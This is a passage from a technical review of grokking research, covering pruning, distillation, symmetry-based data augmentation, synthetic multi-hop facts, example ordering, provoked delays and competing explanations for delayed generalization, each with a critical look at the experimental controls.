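A mask taken after generalization also carries information about the solution, because it marks which weights ended up small. The masks showed the same periodic patterns as the trained weights. After 2,000 epochs, the masked network's weights were periodic, while the ordinary network's still looked random. With 81% of the weights removed, the masked network generalized without weight decay. So weight decay may be needed to find the right connections but not to train them.

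This result depends on the share of weights removed. Removing 90% prevented generalization, while removing only 30% brought a smaller gain. Heavier pruning also made the network fit its training data later, which by itself shortens the measured delay between fitting and generalization.

In another experiment, Minegishi and colleagues started from a network that had only memorized its training data, so they did not need one that had already generalized. They used edge-popup, an algorithm that trains a score for each weight and keeps the highest-scoring weights. They compared edge-popup alone, which leaves the weights' values unchanged, with ordinary training and with a combination of the two. The table gives mean test accuracy over time.

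| Method | Epoch 600 | Epoch 1,000 | Epoch 1,400 | Epoch 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with weight decay | 53% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Edge-popup alone | 68% | 80% | 84% | 92% |
| Both | 82% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

A memorizing network thus already contains most of a generalizing one, and removing connections can be enough to uncover it. Edge-popup is less convincing as a way to save time, because the combination was well ahead of ordinary training at epoch 600 but had no real lead from epoch 1,000 on.

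### Learning from a grokked teacher

In distillation, a student network learns to match a trained teacher's output probabilities. An ordinary label gives only the correct answer, but the probabilities from a teacher that has grokked modular addition also show how the other answers rank, and therefore which frequencies the teacher uses.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, a workshop paper, tested whether such a teacher helps on a different modulus. They first trained a one-layer transformer to generalize on addition or subtraction modulo 113, using 35% of the table. A student then learned the same operation modulo 107 with the loss

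(1 − α) · L_labels + α · KL(teacher, student)

where L_labels is the usual loss on the correct answers, KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and α sets the balance. A temperature softens both sets of probabilities. The comparison uses the outputs at the operator symbol, one position before the network gives its answer, so that the student learns about the operation rather than one particular modulus.

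When trained on 30% of the table, students with a teacher generalized much sooner than those without, whether or not they used weight decay. Students with neither a teacher nor weight decay did not generalize within 15,000 iterations. With 20%, students with a teacher generalized, but those without one had not after 30,000 iterations. The researchers show training curves but do not report the number of runs or quantify the speed-up.

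The weight norm kept rising in students that generalized without weight decay, which agrees with the StableMax results of Prieto and colleagues. Singh and colleagues also used StableMax, so their students without a teacher already generalized faster than they would have with the ordinary softmax.

They conclude that generalizing from less than about 25% of the table is possible only with distillation. The evidence doesn't establish this limit. The transformers in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* grokked with only 20% of the table, so the models trained without a teacher may have needed more than 30,000 iterations to generalize.

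Changing the modulus also leaves many answers the same. For about half of all pairs, a + b is below 107, so the answer is the same modulo 107 and modulo 113. The same is true of subtraction whenever a is at least as large as b. A teacher that has learned the old task may therefore convey many correct answers to the new one, including answers to pairs missing from the student's training set. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) states in its subtitle that soft labels, the teacher's probabilities, can leak the teacher's knowledge of held-out data. So a student that generalizes early hasn't necessarily learned the operation faster from its own examples.

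Singh and colleagues also continued training the network that had grokked modulo 113, now modulo 107. It generalized quickly even without distillation, so in this case the existing weights were enough to avoid most of the delay. However, it rapidly lost its accuracy modulo 113 unless they used distillation, which kept that accuracy near 100%.

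## Can changes to the training data shorten the delay?

Instead of bringing in another model, one can change the training data, in four ways that people often confuse:

| Change | Example | New information for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Adding distinct examples | Training on 50% of the addition table instead of 30% | New answers |
| Adding examples implied by a symmetry | Adding (b, a) for every training pair (a, b) | Only the symmetry, which the experimenter has to know |
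| Changing the order or frequency of examples | Showing some pairs more often than others | No new answers, though a chosen order can carry information |
| Adding related tasks | Training on addition and subtraction together | Answers to the other task, which help only if the tasks share some structure |

The experiments also differ in which plateau they shorten. The grokking plateau comes after a network has fit its training examples, but a network can also get stuck on an initial plateau, before it has learned them. Leaving the initial plateau sooner saves time, but it doesn't shorten the delay between fitting and generalizing.

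### More distinct examples

Adding distinct examples shortens the delay after fitting, as Power and colleagues' original runs showed. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* trains on only 20% of the table because, with larger shares, its networks generalize without the usual delay.

One explanation, which Bertolotti and Cazzola attribute to Kozyrev, is that each new example rules out some weight settings that merely memorize but none that generalize. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) adds that a network in the lazy regime behaves like a kernel model, which has fixed features. It proves that kernel models can't learn modular addition without a constant fraction of all pairs, so doubling the modulus quadruples the number of examples they need. With fewer examples, a network has to leave the lazy regime before it can generalize.

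### Examples implied by a symmetry

Addition is commutative, so a + b = b + a. Suppose the training set is a random 30% of the addition table modulo 97. For any two distinct numbers, the probability that neither order is in the training set is about 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Adding the mirror image (b, a) of every training pair (a, b) therefore gives the training set both orders for about 51% of unordered pairs of distinct numbers, and increases its size from about 2,820 examples to 4,780.

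In *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation*, Park, Kim and Kim (2024) tested this on a two-block transformer with modulus 97 and a weight decay of 0.1. They added the mirror image of every pair in a batch and counted the steps until test accuracy passed 99%, with a limit of 100,000 steps.

| Operation | Random training pairs | Without mirror images (steps) | With mirror images (steps) | Speed-up |
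|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 5,000 | 27,167 | 10,171 | 2.7 |
| a + b | 4,000 | 15,359 | 31,699 | 0.5 |
| a + b | 3,000 | None | None | – |
| a × b | 5,000 | 32,839 | 7,419 | 4.4 |
| a × b | 4,000 | None | 31,419 | – |
| a × b | 3,000 | None | None | – |
| a³ + b³ + a + b | 5,000 | 6,304 | 4,144 | 1.5 |
| a³ + b³ + a + b | 4,000 | 12,929 | 7,129 | 1.8 |
| a³ + b³ + a + b | 3,000 | 48,769 | 33,879 | 1.4 |

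Mirror images helped in most rows, but the measurements are very noisy. Several entries have a reported spread of zero, which suggests a single run, and in others the spread is as large as the mean. Another table in the paper lists 11,647 steps on addition and 20,367 on multiplication for what appears to be the same baseline with 5,000 pairs. Those figures would reduce the speed-ups to 1.1 and 2.7. Each step with mirror images also processes up to twice as many examples.

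Park and colleagues did not run a control with the same number of distinct examples, but their results allow a rough comparison. Adding mirror images to 3,000 random pairs gives about 5,020 distinct pairs, close to the 5,000 random pairs in the baseline. Networks trained on the random pairs did better on all three operations. They generalized on addition and multiplication, where networks trained on the mirrored set failed, and they generalized about five times sooner on the cubic expression. The 5,000 random pairs include at least one order of 78% of all unordered pairs, compared with 54% for the mirrored set. Adding mirror images therefore helps, but less than adding the same number of new pairs.

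It is unclear whether Park and colleagues removed the added mirror images from the test set. Leaving them in would hardly affect the time to reach 99% accuracy, but it could explain why accuracy in the failed addition runs rose from 34% to 53%. If the mirror images stayed in, the network had trained on about 32% of the test pairs and needed to get only 31% of the others right to score 53%.

Mirror images did not help on a² + ab + b². With 8,000 training pairs, final accuracy was 97% with or without them. With 9,000 pairs, they delayed generalization from 1,859 steps to 2,989. In a random set of 8,000 pairs, 72% of unordered pairs already appear in both orders, so the network may learn the symmetry without help.

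*Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) does the reverse by leaving out one order of every pair. A two-layer network trained on half of the remaining examples modulo 53 reached at most 85% test accuracy. Raising the modulus to 75 restored the original number of examples and improved accuracy substantially, though not to 100%. Keeping the modulus at 53 and training on 80% of the examples restored generalization. Much of the damage seems to come from having fewer examples rather than from the missing symmetry. The modulus-75 experiment isn't an exact control because it changes the modulus too, and all these results concern final accuracy rather than the delay.

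A later test combines mirror images with negation, which uses the fact that −a and −b add up to −(a + b). *aiXiv* (2025), a paper about a platform for research by AI systems, includes a machine-written study in which applying these changes with a probability of 15% cut the time to 99% accuracy on addition from 2,363 steps to 920. The study used three seeds. It describes 793 steps at a probability of 30% as slower than 920, so at least one of its statements is wrong. The two symmetries would expand a random 30% of the table to about 76% if applied to every pair, so this speed-up also needs a control with equally many distinct examples.

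Using symmetries to add training examples can reveal every answer. For example, adding 1 to a and subtracting 1 from b leaves the sum unchanged. Repeating this step from one training pair for each of the 97 answers fills in the entire table, which leaves the network no unseen pairs to generalize to. Howe instead imposes commutativity through an extra loss on the hidden vectors, which adds no examples.

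### Synthetic facts for multi-step questions

Questions about the real world have no complete table from which to draw more examples, so in *Grokking in the Wild* (ICML 2025), Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci used language models to write them. A stated fact links two things, such as a person and their spouse. An inferred fact follows from several stated ones. For example, we can infer when a person's spouse was born from two stated facts, who the spouse is and the spouse's year of birth.

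For each relation r, such as "born in", they define the ratio

φ_r = (inferred facts involving r) / (stated facts involving r)

In earlier work, GPT-2-style transformers generalized slowly when the ratio of inferred to stated facts was about 3.6, and faster at ratios up to 18. Real collections of facts usually have lower ratios. If each entity has b outgoing facts on average, each stated fact can be extended in about b ways, so the ratio for two-step questions is at most about b. For n-step questions, the limit is b^(n−1).

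The starting ratio in 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-step questions based on Wikipedia, was about 0.5. Abramov and colleagues expanded two parts of it:

- **Comparison**, such as whether two places are in the same country. They went from 120 stated and 60 inferred facts to 1,000 and 8,000, a ratio of 8.
- **Composition**, which chains relations. They went from 200 stated and 100 inferred facts to 800 and 5,000, a ratio of 6.25.

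The researchers then trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer from scratch for up to 300,000 steps with a weight decay of 1. The harder test uses facts that the network saw stated in training but never as part of a multi-step question. The scores are from the best of three seeds.

| Training data | Comparison, facts used in training questions | Comparison, facts not used in them | Composition, facts used in training questions | Composition, facts not used in them |
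|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 59% | – | 3% |
| With synthetic facts | 100% | 96% | 93% | 7% |

On comparison, the small network beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o (87%) and o1-mini (88%), neither of which had trained on this dataset's synthetic questions. Many comparison questions have yes-or-no answers, so the original 59% is not far above guessing. On composition, the network learned to combine facts it had practised combining, but it almost never combined the others correctly. Replacing short facts with full Wikipedia paragraphs also slowed learning and left only modest gains on the harder test.

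The synthetic facts made late generalization happen but didn't shorten an existing delay. The network reached 100% training accuracy on the original comparison data, but its accuracy on the harder test showed a late rise only when the synthetic facts were included. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) comes closer to removing the delay. It reports that at a ratio of 18 on multi-step questions, models can generalize well even before training accuracy levels off. It suggests that memorization becomes more demanding as inferred facts are added, while a general method for combining facts does not.

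Abramov and colleagues changed the amount of data along with the ratio. The comparison set grew from 180 facts to 9,000, and they included no control with 9,000 facts at the old ratio. The larger number of distinct examples could therefore account for part of the gain.

They also claim that false synthetic facts can strengthen reasoning because they force the network to rely on relations between facts. This is plausible, since a network could learn how to compare two places' countries even if some of the countries are wrong. But they don't compare true and false synthetic facts in otherwise identical runs, and they asked the language model for real places. The experiment shows that a synthetic dataset can help, but it doesn't show that the errors in the dataset contribute.

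### Order and frequency

Curriculum learning means training on easier examples first. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, studied parity, where the answer is the product of k relevant entries of the input, each 1 or −1. If the entries average 0, no single entry is correlated with the answer. If most entries are 1 and their average is μ, the average product of the answer and an entry is μ^(k−1) for a relevant entry and μ^(k+1) for an irrelevant one. With k = 3 and μ = 0.8, these averages are 0.64 and 0.41, so a network can find the relevant entries one by one.

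Abbe and colleagues prove that, in some settings, a two-layer network that sees such sparse inputs first can learn large parities in fewer steps than any fully connected network that sees the same mixture in random order. Their result concerns the total number of training steps, not the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. Truong and colleagues' runs showed that networks can learn parity without such a delay.

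Repeating examples can also help. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, trained transformers to multiply two numbers of up to one million modulo 67. In two-set training, they showed a random subset of the examples more often than the rest. With 100 million distinct examples, for instance, half of all draws came from a subset of 10 million. Every model trained on 600 million examples, counting repeats.

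| Distinct examples | Runs reaching 99%, uniform sampling | Runs reaching 99%, two-set training |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 24% of 25 | 50% of 10 |
| 50 million | 28% of 25 | 50% of 10 |
| 100 million | 0 of 30 | 54% of 26 |
| Unlimited | 0 of 30 | 58% of 26 |

Each of the first three rows compares runs with the same number of distinct examples, so the gain must come from how often the examples appear. Hand-picking the repeated examples brought little or no benefit on a related task, finding greatest common divisors. Mixing repeated and other examples within each batch was essential on both tasks. A smoother scheme, in which sampling frequency falls exponentially across the dataset, also worked.

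However, Charton and Kempe don't report a grokking delay. Models with unlimited data almost never see an example twice, so they can't be stuck after memorizing a training set. Their 3% accuracy means they had not begun to learn the task, and repetition helped models leave this initial plateau. Models with 10 million distinct examples or fewer did overfit, and none learned to multiply.

*Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) explains how repeating training examples might shorten the delay. In a two-layer network, the hidden weights learn slowly while the output weights are small. On a random sample of N examples, chance correlations push the output weights with a strength of about 1/√N. On the full set of inputs, the push is about 1/d for the simplest parity, where d is the number of entries per input. With d = 100 and N = 2,500, the push is about 0.02 on the sample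 and 0.01 on the full set. The small sample therefore makes the output weights grow sooner, and the hidden weights then learn faster.

Random labels are a good test of this explanation. Networks that trained first on a small set with random labels, then on the real task, learned about as fast as those that started with a small set of real labels. A similar first phase also sped up a transformer's learning of modular addition. The small set evidently helps even when its labels carry no information about the task. On parity, choosing better initial weight sizes or learning rates for each layer removed most or all of the advantage. This speed-up, too, comes from learning starting sooner. On a parity of 6 relevant bits out of 20, training on 16,384 inputs took 1,500 steps, compared with more than 2,000 for all 1,048,576 inputs, and each step took far less computation.

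*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, makes a much stronger claim about order. LeDoux trained networks on 0.3% of the addition table modulo 9,973, about 300,000 pairs, and changed only the order of the examples. With two orders that stayed fixed from epoch to epoch, test accuracy reached 99.5%, by epoch 487 for one and epoch 659 for the other. With reshuffling, test accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 epochs. A third fixed order, designed to be harmful, prevented learning.

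The proposed mechanism is that a step on batch A changes the gradient of the next batch B by about −ηH_B∇L_A, where η is the learning rate, ∇L_A is A's gradient and H_B describes the curvature of B's loss. If the order stays fixed, these changes can add up in one direction, so 10,000 of them have 10,000 times the effect of one, compared with only about 100 times if they point in random directions.

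All runs use the same set of examples, so the experiment controls exactly for distinct examples. LeDoux interprets the result as removing the grokking delay by bypassing memorization. About 0.3% of test pairs are mirror images of training pairs, so the reshuffled network could have reached its 0.30% by memorizing its training pairs and learning that addition is commutative. The match could also be a coincidence. Because this network never generalized, the experiment can't be used to calculate a speed-up. Example order also can't explain the delay in full-batch runs such as Howe's.

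### Related tasks

Furuta and colleagues trained transformers on several operations at once, using 30% of each operation's table. Mixing a + b with ab + b promoted grokking, as did mixing a² + b², a² + ab + b² and (a + b)². On their own, ab + b and a² + ab + b² had both needed a larger share of their tables to grok. Mixing (a + b)³ with similar cubic expressions improved test accuracy. A mixture contains more examples in total, but no more of any one operation. A control with the same total number of examples from unrelated operations would show whether the similarity between tasks matters.

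Adding tasks can also make training harder. *Learning to grok* (2024) trained transformers on many sums such as 5a + 26b and found them hard to learn simultaneously. The training loss typically stalled near 3.0 unless the tasks were chosen carefully and each batch contained every task equally often. This plateau occurs at the start of training, so the two remedies help the network start learning rather than shorten a delay after it has fit the training data.

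*Small Models, Smarter Learning* (2025) measures how large a model must be to learn a task, not how long it takes, so its results can't establish an effect on the delay. Training on addition and multiplication together reduced the required size by a factor of about 3.6 for non-prime moduli but gave no benefit for prime ones. Training on multiplication together with finding the larger of two numbers reduced it by a factor of about 3.3 even for primes. Since most grokking experiments use prime moduli, adding multiplication to addition may do little for them.

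## How is grokking provoked on purpose, and how is late generalization prevented?

Most networks trained on ordinary data generalize while they fit their training examples, so researchers who want to study delayed generalization there have to induce it. They usually start with oversized weights, as Liu and colleagues did on images, film reviews and molecules. Researchers later tested Grokfast and egalitarian gradient descent on these induced delays, and the methods' large speed-ups depend on how the delay arose.

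### Large weights, few examples, weak decay

Liu and colleagues found that a network with a large weight norm can fit its training data without generalizing. To induce grokking, they therefore multiply every starting weight by a factor α above 1, keep only a small part of the training data, and use weak weight decay so that the norm falls slowly. The small dataset is essential. With the full datasets, training and test error responded to the weight norm in much the same way, so generalization would not lag behind fitting.

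The first test varied the starting weights and weight decay of a small network trained to imitate another network of the same shape from 100 examples. With starting weights at half the default size, the network generalized quickly at every weight decay. At twice the default size, it didn't generalize within 100,000 steps without decay, generalized late with a decay of 0.03, and generalized sooner with a decay of 1. The decay didn't affect how long the network took to fit the training examples.

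They then applied the recipe to three standard datasets:

| Dataset and task | Network | Examples | Starting weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, recognizing digits | Three-layer feed-forward | 1,000 of 60,000 | Enlarged (9 times in one experiment) | Fits quickly, generalizes much later |
| IMDb, telling positive from negative film reviews | LSTM, which reads a text word by word | 1,000 of 50,000 | 6 times | Fits within 100 steps, starts to generalize around step 1,000 |
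| QM9, predicting how easily an electric field distorts a molecule | Graph network, which works on atoms and bonds | 200 | 3 times | Test loss drops sharply around step 10,000 |

None of the three showed a delay at the default starting size. The IMDb comparison doesn't isolate the effect of starting size, because the enlarged network had a weight decay of 1 and the ordinary one had none. The late rise on IMDb was also less sharp than on MNIST or modular addition.

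According to Liu and colleagues, modular addition needs no such treatment because it depends more on learned features than MNIST does. MNIST's raw pixels are already informative, so good features raise accuracy only from about 95% to 100%, whereas on modular addition they raise it from chance to 100%. A network that starts with arbitrary symbols needs large weights to memorize the answers, and those weights are too large for the general solution.

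On MNIST with α = 9, the time to generalize was inversely proportional to weight decay for decays between about 0.1 and 1. With weaker decay, the network generalized sooner than this relationship would imply, so something besides weight decay was probably also moving it towards a general solution.

### Starting in the lazy regime

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute the delay in generalization to lazy training, in which the network fits its data while its features barely change. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant is one way to induce lazy training. Suppose the output is a·u·v, where u and v are trainable weights that start at 1 and a is fixed. To raise the output by 1, each weight must grow by 41% if a = 1 but by only 0.5% if a = 100. A large a therefore lets the network fit its training data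 long before its features have changed much.

Enlarging the starting weights has a similar effect. In a three-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying every weight by 8 multiplies the outputs by 8³ = 512. Training on 1,000 images of digits corrects the outputs for those images, but large errors can remain on others.

According to Kumar and colleagues, a lazy start delays generalization only under two further conditions. The network's initial features must suit the task poorly, or the lazy solution would already generalize. The dataset must be large enough for the network to generalize eventually, but small enough that test loss does not follow training loss from the start. They report that they could also control grokking on MNIST, in one-layer transformers and in networks that imitate a teacher by changing how lazily training begins.

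The position paper *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) expresses the same idea as a ratio between the size of the starting weights and the size of the targets. It recommends lowering this ratio to remove the delay, either by scaling up the targets or by scaling down the inputs, the starting weights or the output. Reversing any of these changes should make training lazier and can provoke a delay.

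*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) analyses large starting weights combined with small weight decay. Early and late in training, the network favours different solutions that fit the same data. A small example shows how this can happen:

1. A linear model has two coefficients, and each is the product of two trainable weights. One of the two starts large and the other at zero. The correct answer is simply the first feature.
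2. The only training example has features (2, 1) and answer 2. While the large weights barely change, training behaves like ordinary linear regression and finds the coefficients (0.8, 0.4). These fit the example, but for a test input of (1, −3) they give −0.4 instead of 1.
3. Weight decay then shrinks the large weights. The smallest sum of two squared weights whose product is c is 2|c|, so decay on the weights acts as an L1 penalty on the coefficients. The correct coefficients (1, 0) have a smaller absolute sum than (0.8, 0.4), and the model slowly moves towards them.

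The third step takes longer when weight decay is smaller. Xu, Vardi and Safran object that the paper's general theorem doesn't quite prove grokking, because it guarantees only that training reaches a point satisfying certain optimality conditions, and such a point need not be the best solution. According to the paper, the late preference can also arise without weight decay, though the transition may then be less sharp.

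### Irrelevant inputs and weak signals

The data can also delay generalization. Miller and colleagues provoked grokking by adding input dimensions that carry no information about the answer. Xu, Vardi and Safran mention that this work also covered models other than neural networks, including Bayesian ones.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, a preprint, calculate how such dimensions cause a delay. Each of their n examples has a label y of 1 or −1, one useful feature equal to εy, and d irrelevant features of random noise. The useful feature determines the label exactly, but it is weak when ε is small. The model's output is

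uv · εy + w·z = θy + w·z

where z holds the irrelevant features, u, v and w are trainable, and θ = εuv measures how much the model relies on the useful feature. Test accuracy depends only on the ratio of θ to the length of w.

The weights w adjust quickly and fit the labels through chance correlations. This removes most of the training error, and with it most of the gradient that would make θ grow. If γ = d/n is below 1, a fraction of about 1 − γ remains. As θ slowly rises towards 1, the irrelevant weights shrink in proportion to 1 − θ. Without weight decay, the time to reach the target accuracy is about

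T = 1/(2ε(1 − γ)) · ln[(1 − θ₀)δ / (θ₀(1 − δ))]

where θ₀ is the starting value of θ and δ is the value it must reach. Time here means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

The table shows this calculation for 400 examples, ε = 0.01 and θ₀ = 0.01. The middle column is the training accuracy possible with the irrelevant features alone, calculated from how well random features fit random labels.

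| Irrelevant features | Early training accuracy | Time to 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 63% | 220 |
| 200 | 84% | 510 |
| 360 | 99.9% | 3,100 |
| 440 | 100% | Never |

With 40 irrelevant features, the model can't fit its training data early, so it learns slowly but doesn't grok. With 360, it fits the training data almost at once and generalizes much later. If irrelevant features outnumber examples, the model uses them to fit every label exactly, which leaves no gradient to strengthen the useful feature. In Gning and Dohmatob's experiments with 400 examples and 360 irrelevant features, the measured times matched the formula whenever the model reached the target.

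Making the signal ten times stronger shortens the delay tenfold. Smaller starting weights lengthen the delay, the opposite of their effect in Liu and colleagues' recipe. Lowering θ₀ from 0.01 to 0.001 adds about 1,150 to the 3,100, because the weight on the useful feature has further to grow. Shrinking the starting weights therefore helps when they support the wrong solution but can hurt when they support the right one.

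The delay in this model occurs without weight decay, and adding weight decay lengthens it. In the case with 360 irrelevant features, a decay of 0.0001 raises the predicted time from 3,100 to 3,900, and a decay of 0.001 prevents the model from ever reaching 95%. As in the two-coefficient example, decay on u and v acts as an L1 penalty on their product. Here the penalty falls on the useful feature's product, which needs to be large because the feature is weak.

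*On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) describes a delay in generalization that requires neither large starting weights nor weight decay. The model classifies an input x by the sign of w·x + b, and the best boundary between the classes has b = 0. Late in training, the examples closest to the boundary produce almost all the gradient. If most of them belong to one class, they move b towards a fixed nonzero value, while the length of w grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The boundary's distance from its best position is |b| divided by that length, so the distance at step 1,000 halves only by about step 1,000,000. Test accuracy can be reduced throughout, even though the model classifies every training example correctly.

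### What does a speed-up on a provoked delay mean?

Lee and colleagues tested Grokfast on MNIST with 1,000 training images and starting weights 8 times the usual size. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob repeated the test with the same network and added egalitarian gradient descent (EGD). Both papers report one result per method.

| Study | Method | Steps to threshold | Time (s) | Speed-up in steps | Final accuracy |
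|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | AdamW | 44,022 | 1,928 | 1 | 89.8% |
| Lee and colleagues | Grokfast | 2,001 | 88 | 22.0 | 91.2% |
| Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob | AdamW | 43,100 | 660 | 1 | 89.0% |
| Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob | Grokfast | 1,800 | 28.7 | 23.9 | 91.0% |
| Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob | EGD, exact | 700 | 24.3 | 61.6 | 91.9% |
| Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob | EGD, randomized, rank 16 | 600 | 11.7 | 71.8 | 91.3% |
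| Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob | EGD, randomized, rank 4 | 500 | 9.2 | 86.2 | 91.5% |

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob use an accuracy threshold of 85%. Lee and colleagues' table gives 95%, which can't be right because no run got above 91.2%. Lee and colleagues probably mean 95% of the final accuracy, or about 85%. Exact EGD needed far fewer steps than Grokfast but saved little time, because each step took about twice as long. The randomized versions were about three times as fast as Grokfast.

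The filter probably contributed little to Grokfast's 22-fold speed-up. Its strength in this experiment was λ = 0.1, so it could enlarge the slow part of the gradient by at most 10%. The Grokfast run also had a weight decay of 2, which at a learning rate of 0.001 halves a weight every 347 steps. Decay alone could therefore shrink weights from 8 times the default size back to that size in about 1,040 steps. Lee and colleagues don't state the baseline's decay. If it was AdamW's usual default of 0.01, the same shrinkage would take about 208,000 steps. A run with a decay of 2 and no filter would show how much the filter contributed, but neither paper reports one.

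The more basic comparison is with default starting weights. Anyone training this network could avoid the delay by simply not multiplying the weights by 8. Liu and colleagues report no delay at the default size but give no step count, and neither accelerator paper includes such a run. These results therefore don't show whether Grokfast or EGD would beat plain AdamW with default weights on the same 1,000 images. The speed-ups measure how much a method shortens a delay that the experimenters created. They are useful for studying that delay, but they are weak evidence that the method would speed up normal training.

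The IMDb and QM9 experiments have the same limitation, and Lee and colleagues report only the best values reached, not how long they took:

| Task | Measure | Baseline | Grokfast |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Best validation accuracy | 84% | 90% |
| IMDb | Lowest validation loss | 0.517 | 0.412 |
| QM9 | Lowest validation loss | 0.00659 | 0.00348 |

The datasets are tiny. The IMDb experiment used 1,000 reviews, 250 of them for validation, so six percentage points equal 15 reviews. The QM9 experiment used 100 molecules, half of them for validation. The IMDb run with Grokfast also used a weight decay of 10, and the baseline's decay is again unstated. The QM9 run used a weight decay of only 0.01, so strong decay is less likely to explain its gain.

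Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob also ran a test that doesn't depend on a provoked delay. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and shuffled all the labels partway through. With one shuffle, adding EGD to Adam raised the area under the accuracy curve from 43.0 to 79.2. This suggests that EGD can help a network relearn quickly, but the experiment tracked training accuracy, so it doesn't show whether EGD improves generalization.

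### Never, or not yet?

Whether a run that failed within its budget could still generalize with more training depends on what continues to move the weights.

Some training sets have too few examples to contain the information a network needs to generalize. If the training set were 1% of the addition table modulo 97, about 14 of the 97 numbers would typically appear in no training pair. A network that receives each number as an arbitrary symbol could not learn what those 14 mean, however long it trained.

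When the training set is a larger share of the table, it is harder to show that a network will never generalize. Liu and colleagues estimate that a transformer needs about 25% of the table for addition modulo 113, yet the transformers in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* generalized with 20% on a similar task. If generalization time kept growing as fast with smaller shares as it did in Power and colleagues' runs, going from 25% to 20% would make training about six times as long. A network that seems to have too few examples may therefore just have been stopped too early.

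Liu and colleagues also study a toy version of ordinary addition, in which 45 examples are enough for the model to generalize but 35 are not. With 35, they find no path of low training loss from the memorizing solution to the general one, and conclude that no amount of training would help. They base this conclusion on a simplified picture of the loss with only two variables.

**No effective regularization.** Ridge regression without weight decay never generalizes, because nothing else corrects the starting weights in the unconstrained directions. In other settings, a lack of weight decay often only delays generalization. The QM9 network generalized without weight decay, as did Gning and Dohmatob's model when it had fewer irrelevant features than examples. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) notes that without weight decay, the transition from lazy training to feature learning tends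 to come much later and be less sharp.

Excessive regularization can also make the failure to generalize permanent. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, strong weight decay pushes the accuracy of the final solution below the target, so training longer doesn't help.

Softmax collapse, in which saturated outputs make the gradient vanish, can stall a network without weight decay for as long as it uses the same number format and loss, even if it could generalize with StableMax. Weight decay gradually lowers the logits until the gradient returns, so the stall need not last.

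Training for longer is the simplest way to check whether a network that seems unable to generalize eventually will. Truong and colleagues' networks clamped at a high norm appeared to fail, but they generalized with more training. When a longer run would take too much compute, researchers can measure the generalization time at several milder settings and extrapolate. If the predicted time exceeds the training budget, the failed run is not evidence that generalization was impossible.

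## What do these interventions show about the cause of the delay?

Methods that make a network generalize sooner usually change several things at once, so their success alone doesn't identify the cause of the delay. Stronger weight decay, for example, lowers the weight norm, which shrinks the logits and raises the effective learning rate, and it may also help the network leave the lazy regime. If the network then generalizes sooner, any of these changes could be the reason.

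A matched control narrows down the possible causes of the delay. The experimenter trains two networks from the same starting weights on the same examples, changes one suspected cause in only one of them, and keeps a rival cause equal in both. In the temperature experiments, for instance, Truong changed the size of the logits while holding the weight norm fixed.

Holding a quantity fixed rules out only that quantity as the cause. In another experiment, Truong kept the total norm fixed and moved part of it from the embedding to the output matrix. With modulus 97, this cut the median generalization time from 1,975 steps to 1,150. The logit size was almost the same (32.4 and 32.6), so neither it nor the total norm can explain the difference. One possible cause is the embedding's effective learning rate. The embedding's norm fell from 29 to 14, so a step of a given length turned its vectors about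 twice as far.

### Five accounts of the delay

The experiments in the earlier sections bear on five accounts of what takes the time:

| Account | What takes the time | A result in favour | A result against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow shrinking of weights | Weight decay has to remove weights that fit only the training data | The delay often falls in inverse proportion to weight decay | Networks generalize even when a clamp stops the norm from falling |
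| Saturated outputs | Near-certain predictions leave little useful gradient | Lowering the logits with a temperature removes most of the slowdown that a larger norm causes | A larger norm also slows training with squared error, which keeps outputs near fixed targets |
| Unequal speeds | Generalization depends on weak gradient directions, which training follows slowly | Egalitarian gradient descent and Muon usually need fewer steps | Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's networks still generalized thousands of steps late with equalized hidden-layer updates |
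| Late departure from the lazy regime | The network fits its data while its features barely change | Making training lazier can provoke a delay | A delay remains after careful tuning of the starting weights |
| Slow formation of features | The network has to build features that suit the task | Fourier inputs remove the delay on modular addition | Linear models with fixed features can also generalize late |

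Proofs in simple models show that some of these causes can delay generalization by themselves, but only interventions on real networks can show which causes operate there. In ridge regression, the cause is slow shrinking of the weights. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, the cause is unequal speeds, since the weight on the weak useful feature grows slowly. Their model uses squared error, needs no weight decay and has the useful feature from the start, so the other accounts don't apply to it. Gning and Dohmatob suggest that the change from lazy training to feature learning may reflect a similar gap between fast and slow processes.

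### Do the weights have to shrink?

Truong directly tested whether the delay comes from the weights shrinking slowly. He copied each network at step 800, after it had fitted its training data, then let one copy's weight norm fall normally and held the other's fixed. For arithmetic modulo 59, the free copy generalized 4,225 steps later and the held copy 7,200 steps later. For modulo 97, the figures were 1,950 and 6,600. Letting the weights shrink sped up generalization, but the held copies generalized too.

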